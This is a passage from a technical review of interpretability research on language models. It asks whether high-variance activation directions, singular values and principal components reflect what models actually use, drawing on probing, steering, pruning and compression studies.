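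Logistic regression fits the direction that best separates true statements from false ones, which may differ from the direction along which activations change with truth. Marks and Tegmark show that, with unlimited data and equal covariance $\Sigma$ within the two groups, it finds $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the group means. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions with little variance.

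In the earlier two-coordinate example, truth shifts the first coordinate by 1 or −1, the topic adds the same random amount (standard deviation 2) to both coordinates, and the best probe subtracts the second from the first. The variance is 0.5 along the probe and 5 along the difference of means. After scaling, the probe's step is $(1, -1)$ and the difference of means is $(2, 0)$, so if the model reads truth from the first coordinate, the probe's step has half the effect. In that case, the lower-variance direction is better for reading truth but worse for changing the answer.

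Two other results show that how well a probe can read truth from a direction is a poor guide to how much the model uses that direction. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish words, but reduced the effect of the difference of means in the 13B model from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. The direction from unlikely to likely text changed answers from false to true with a score of about 0.7 in both models, although probes trained on that text were unreliable at classifying truth. True statements about Spanish words are usually also more probable than false ones, so a direction can change these answers without representing truth.

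### Small singular values in weight matrices

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for learned structure in the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, the weights are random, and the singular values of an $m \times n$ matrix with independent entries of standard deviation $s$ fall almost entirely between

$$s\,\big(\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{m}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad s\,\big(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{m}\big)$$

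when the matrix is large and $n \geq m$. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law applied to weights. Values outside the range after training suggest that the model learned something in those directions.

The attention matrices that compute queries, keys and values had many unusually large singular values. The matrix that maps the attention heads' outputs back into the residual stream stayed close to random. In Pythia and BERT, feed-forward matrices also had unusually small singular values.

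Staats and colleagues then checked whether the unusual values correspond to structure in the activations. They computed the covariance matrix of the activations entering each weight matrix, took its eigenvectors $f_j$, and found the best match for each of the weight matrix's input directions $v_k$:

$$O_k = \max_j\,(v_k \cdot f_j) .$$

In 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a best match of only about 0.12. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, the match exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and was much lower in between. In Pythia, the matches for the smallest singular values developed late in training.

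To test whether the model uses these directions, researchers sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups and set one group to zero in all matrices of a given type. They then measured the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. In Pythia, removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity a lot. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values raised perplexity less. But in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth changed the weights less than removing a middle tenth, yet raised perplexity more.

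They attribute this to the shape of the matrices. A random square matrix has many singular values close to zero, so it nearly erases the corresponding directions even without training. A feed-forward matrix in Pythia is four times as long as it is wide, so when its entries are random, its smallest singular value is still a third of its largest. Training can weaken one direction relative to the others by lowering its singular value.

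The small values mattered even more after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues found that removing them from BERT before training it to answer yes-or-no questions hardly changed its accuracy, but removing them after training reduced it sharply. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth of the values can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues warn in the preprint that pruning could also erase a model's alignment, but these experiments didn't test that.

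This is good evidence against ranking weight directions by singular value alone, but it says little about activation variance. The variance that a weight matrix passes on from input direction $v_k$ is

$$\nu_k^2\; v_k^{\top} F\, v_k ,$$

where $\nu_k$ is the singular value and $F$ is the covariance matrix of the input. A singular value of 0.5 on a direction with variance 100 passes on a variance of 25, while a singular value of 1 on a direction with variance 4 passes on only 4. The best match $O_k$ doesn't show whether $f_j$ has high or low variance. Some of the important small singular values could therefore belong to high-variance activation directions that the model has learned to turn down.

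### Concept directions in 17 models

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, set out to test something else. An earlier theory holds that the right way to compare concept directions is to whiten them first, using the covariance of the output matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for each token. Acharya and colleagues expected whitening to help carry a concept direction $v$ from one language to another:

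$$\hat v = \Sigma_{\text{target}}^{1/2}\, Q^{\top}\, \Sigma_{\text{source}}^{-1/2}\, v .$$

Here each $\Sigma$ comes from the output vectors of one language's tokens, and $Q$ is a rotation that aligns the two whitened spaces.

The hypothesis failed, as the whitened method beat a plain rotation in only 50.3% of comparisons over 17 models and four language pairs. A control version that kept the eigenvalues of each $\Sigma$ but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones won 51.0%, so the real eigenvectors made no measurable difference.

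While examining these eigenvectors, they noticed that concept directions seemed to have little component along the leading ones. They used 27 concepts, such as male–female, country–capital and verb endings, and computed each direction as the average difference between final-layer activations for pairs of words. For each direction, they plotted the cumulative share of its squared length along the leading eigenvectors against those eigenvectors' cumulative share of the variance. They scored the direction by the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, with a negative score meaning that it lies mostly along low-variance eigenvectors. The average score was negative for all 17 models, with an overall mean of −0.282.

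But these scores should be compared with those of random directions, which are also negative. With eigenvalues of 6, 3 and 1, for example, the first eigenvector holds 60% of the variance, while a random direction has on average a third of its squared length along each eigenvector. Its expected score is about −0.17, even though it was chosen without regard to variance. In the nine Qwen models, random directions scored −0.16 to −0.21 and concept directions −0.22 to −0.40, so the effect is real but smaller than a comparison with zero suggests.

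The paper also takes the leading eigenvectors that together contain half of a concept direction's squared length and measures their share of the variance, with a random baseline for every model. This share averaged 93% for concept directions and 76% for random directions. It was clearly higher for concepts in fourteen models, almost the same for both in two small Llama models, and lower for concepts in OLMoE-1B-7B (62% against 74%).

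Subtracting paired words could also create the effect by cancelling whatever the words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the test with SAE features and linear probes, and those scores were also negative. In Qwen2.5-3B, though, the probes scored almost the same as random directions (−0.185 versus −0.175).

A more basic problem is that the study's eigenvectors come from the output matrix, so its "variance" is not the variance of activations. An eigenvalue of the output matrix's second moment is the average squared change in token scores when the final activation moves one unit along the eigenvector. This measures something close to sensitivity, the $g_k^2$ in the formula for removal. The study therefore doesn't show whether concepts avoid the leading principal components of activations.

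The same caution applies to the steering experiment, in which Acharya and colleagues split each concept direction into its parts along the top and bottom 10% of eigenvectors and added each part to the activations at four layers. In Gemma-2-2B, at one strength, the top part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the bottom part by 1.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B the increases were 383% and 223%. We'd expect some of this difference because the directions were chosen for their effect on token scores. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same asymmetry at low strength, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. The researchers also chose which strengths to highlight after seeing the results.

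They also trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from each section of the spectrum. The top 10% gave higher accuracy in six of eight models, but by at most about five percentage points (62.8% against 57.6% in Llama-3.2-3B). The title's contrast between loud syntax and quiet concepts overstates the difference, since both ends of the spectrum carry plenty of syntactic information.

### Compression by PCA on activations

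The strongest evidence that variance and use tend to go together comes from compression. SliceGPT, which Ashkboos and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes a model smaller by deleting the directions in which its activations vary least. It relies on the fact that rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Once the learned weights of the normalisation have moved into the neighbouring matrices, normalising a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating a normalised one. For a matrix $A$ that reads from the residual stream and any rotation $Q$,

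$$A h = (A Q^{\top})(Q h) ,$$

so the model can work with rotated activations $Qh$ and adjusted weights $AQ^{\top}$ and still produce the same outputs. SliceGPT chooses $Q$ so that the new coordinates are principal components. It then deletes the last coordinates, together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

Ashkboos and colleagues deleted low-variance directions from language models, which removed about a quarter of the parameters. They report that LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks, while the much smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. Low-variance directions therefore matter little for these tasks, at least in the larger model. Deleting the same number of random directions would show how much of this success comes from choosing them by variance.

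In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, however, Wang and colleagues had to keep nearly all of the residual stream's components to preserve Llama 3.1 8B's predictions. This result probably differs from the multiple-choice results partly because the tests use different measures of performance. A multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as its score remains the highest, whereas prediction loss changes with any change in the probability of the correct token.

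Some more recent compression methods refine the use of variance by running PCA separately inside each attention head and keeping a different number of components at each layer. Others move away from variance and rank the singular components of weight matrices by their predicted effect on the loss instead of by their size. In Kim's distillation test, a variance threshold produced a worse student for Gemma-3-4B than uniform widths did, which is a reason for such changes.

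### Moving activations along the leading components

Fernando and Guitchounts tested the effect of moving an activation within the plane of the first two principal components. They ran one short prompt through Llama 3.1 8B and, at a chosen layer, replaced the activation with a point from a grid in that plane. They then tracked the activation through the next twelve half-layers.

The path tended to return towards its normal course after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far from it after changes at layer 0 or 31. The recovery suggests that later blocks respond to the change, because the displacement would have stayed the same size if they had added their usual updates.

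It's less clear that they respond to the leading components specifically. Each grid point consists only of a mean and two coordinates, so the replacement also erased the activation's information in the other 4,094 dimensions. The experiment didn't test comparable changes along low-variance directions, and it measured the path in the plane, not the model's predictions.

Tests that replaced or shifted fewer components give clearer evidence. Dai and colleagues changed Qwen3-1.7B's predictions by patching only the top eight components. Lee and Vijayan found large differences in effect among the first 30 components, which they ranked by fit to a task rather than by variance. So leading components can matter to the output, but their variance ranking is a poor guide to which ones matter for a particular task.

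### How the choice of text changes the result

Average loss can hide the importance of a direction the model rarely uses. Suppose a model uses one direction only for a concept that appears at one token in 1,000, and deleting the direction raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.005 and perplexity by 0.5%, so the deletion looks harmless. On text where the concept appears at every second token, the average loss rises by 2.5 and perplexity becomes about twelve times as high. The direction's variance is also much larger in that text, so PCA on it would probably have kept the direction.

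The model is therefore most likely to rely on its high-variance directions when the texts differ mainly in whatever determines the output. In LLaMA-2-13B, PC1 of the city statements separated true from false, and shifting activations along the difference between the true and false means of the same statements strongly changed the model's answers. On ordinary text, the model could use the same truth direction even if that direction accounts for only a tiny share of the variance.

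Massive activations inflate a direction's variance far beyond its influence on most predictions. Normalisation divides each vector by its length, so a step of a given size has a thousandth of the effect on a vector that is a thousand times longer. Massive activations do have a function, since preventing them in LLaMA3 8B also eliminated its attention sinks.

A direct test would apply two interventions to the same set of activations in one model and measure the loss on several kinds of text. The first would remove equal numbers of components from different parts of the spectrum, and the second would shift the activations by equal distances along those components. Comparing the results would show whether the leading components matter because the model is sensitive to them or only because removing them changes the activations more.
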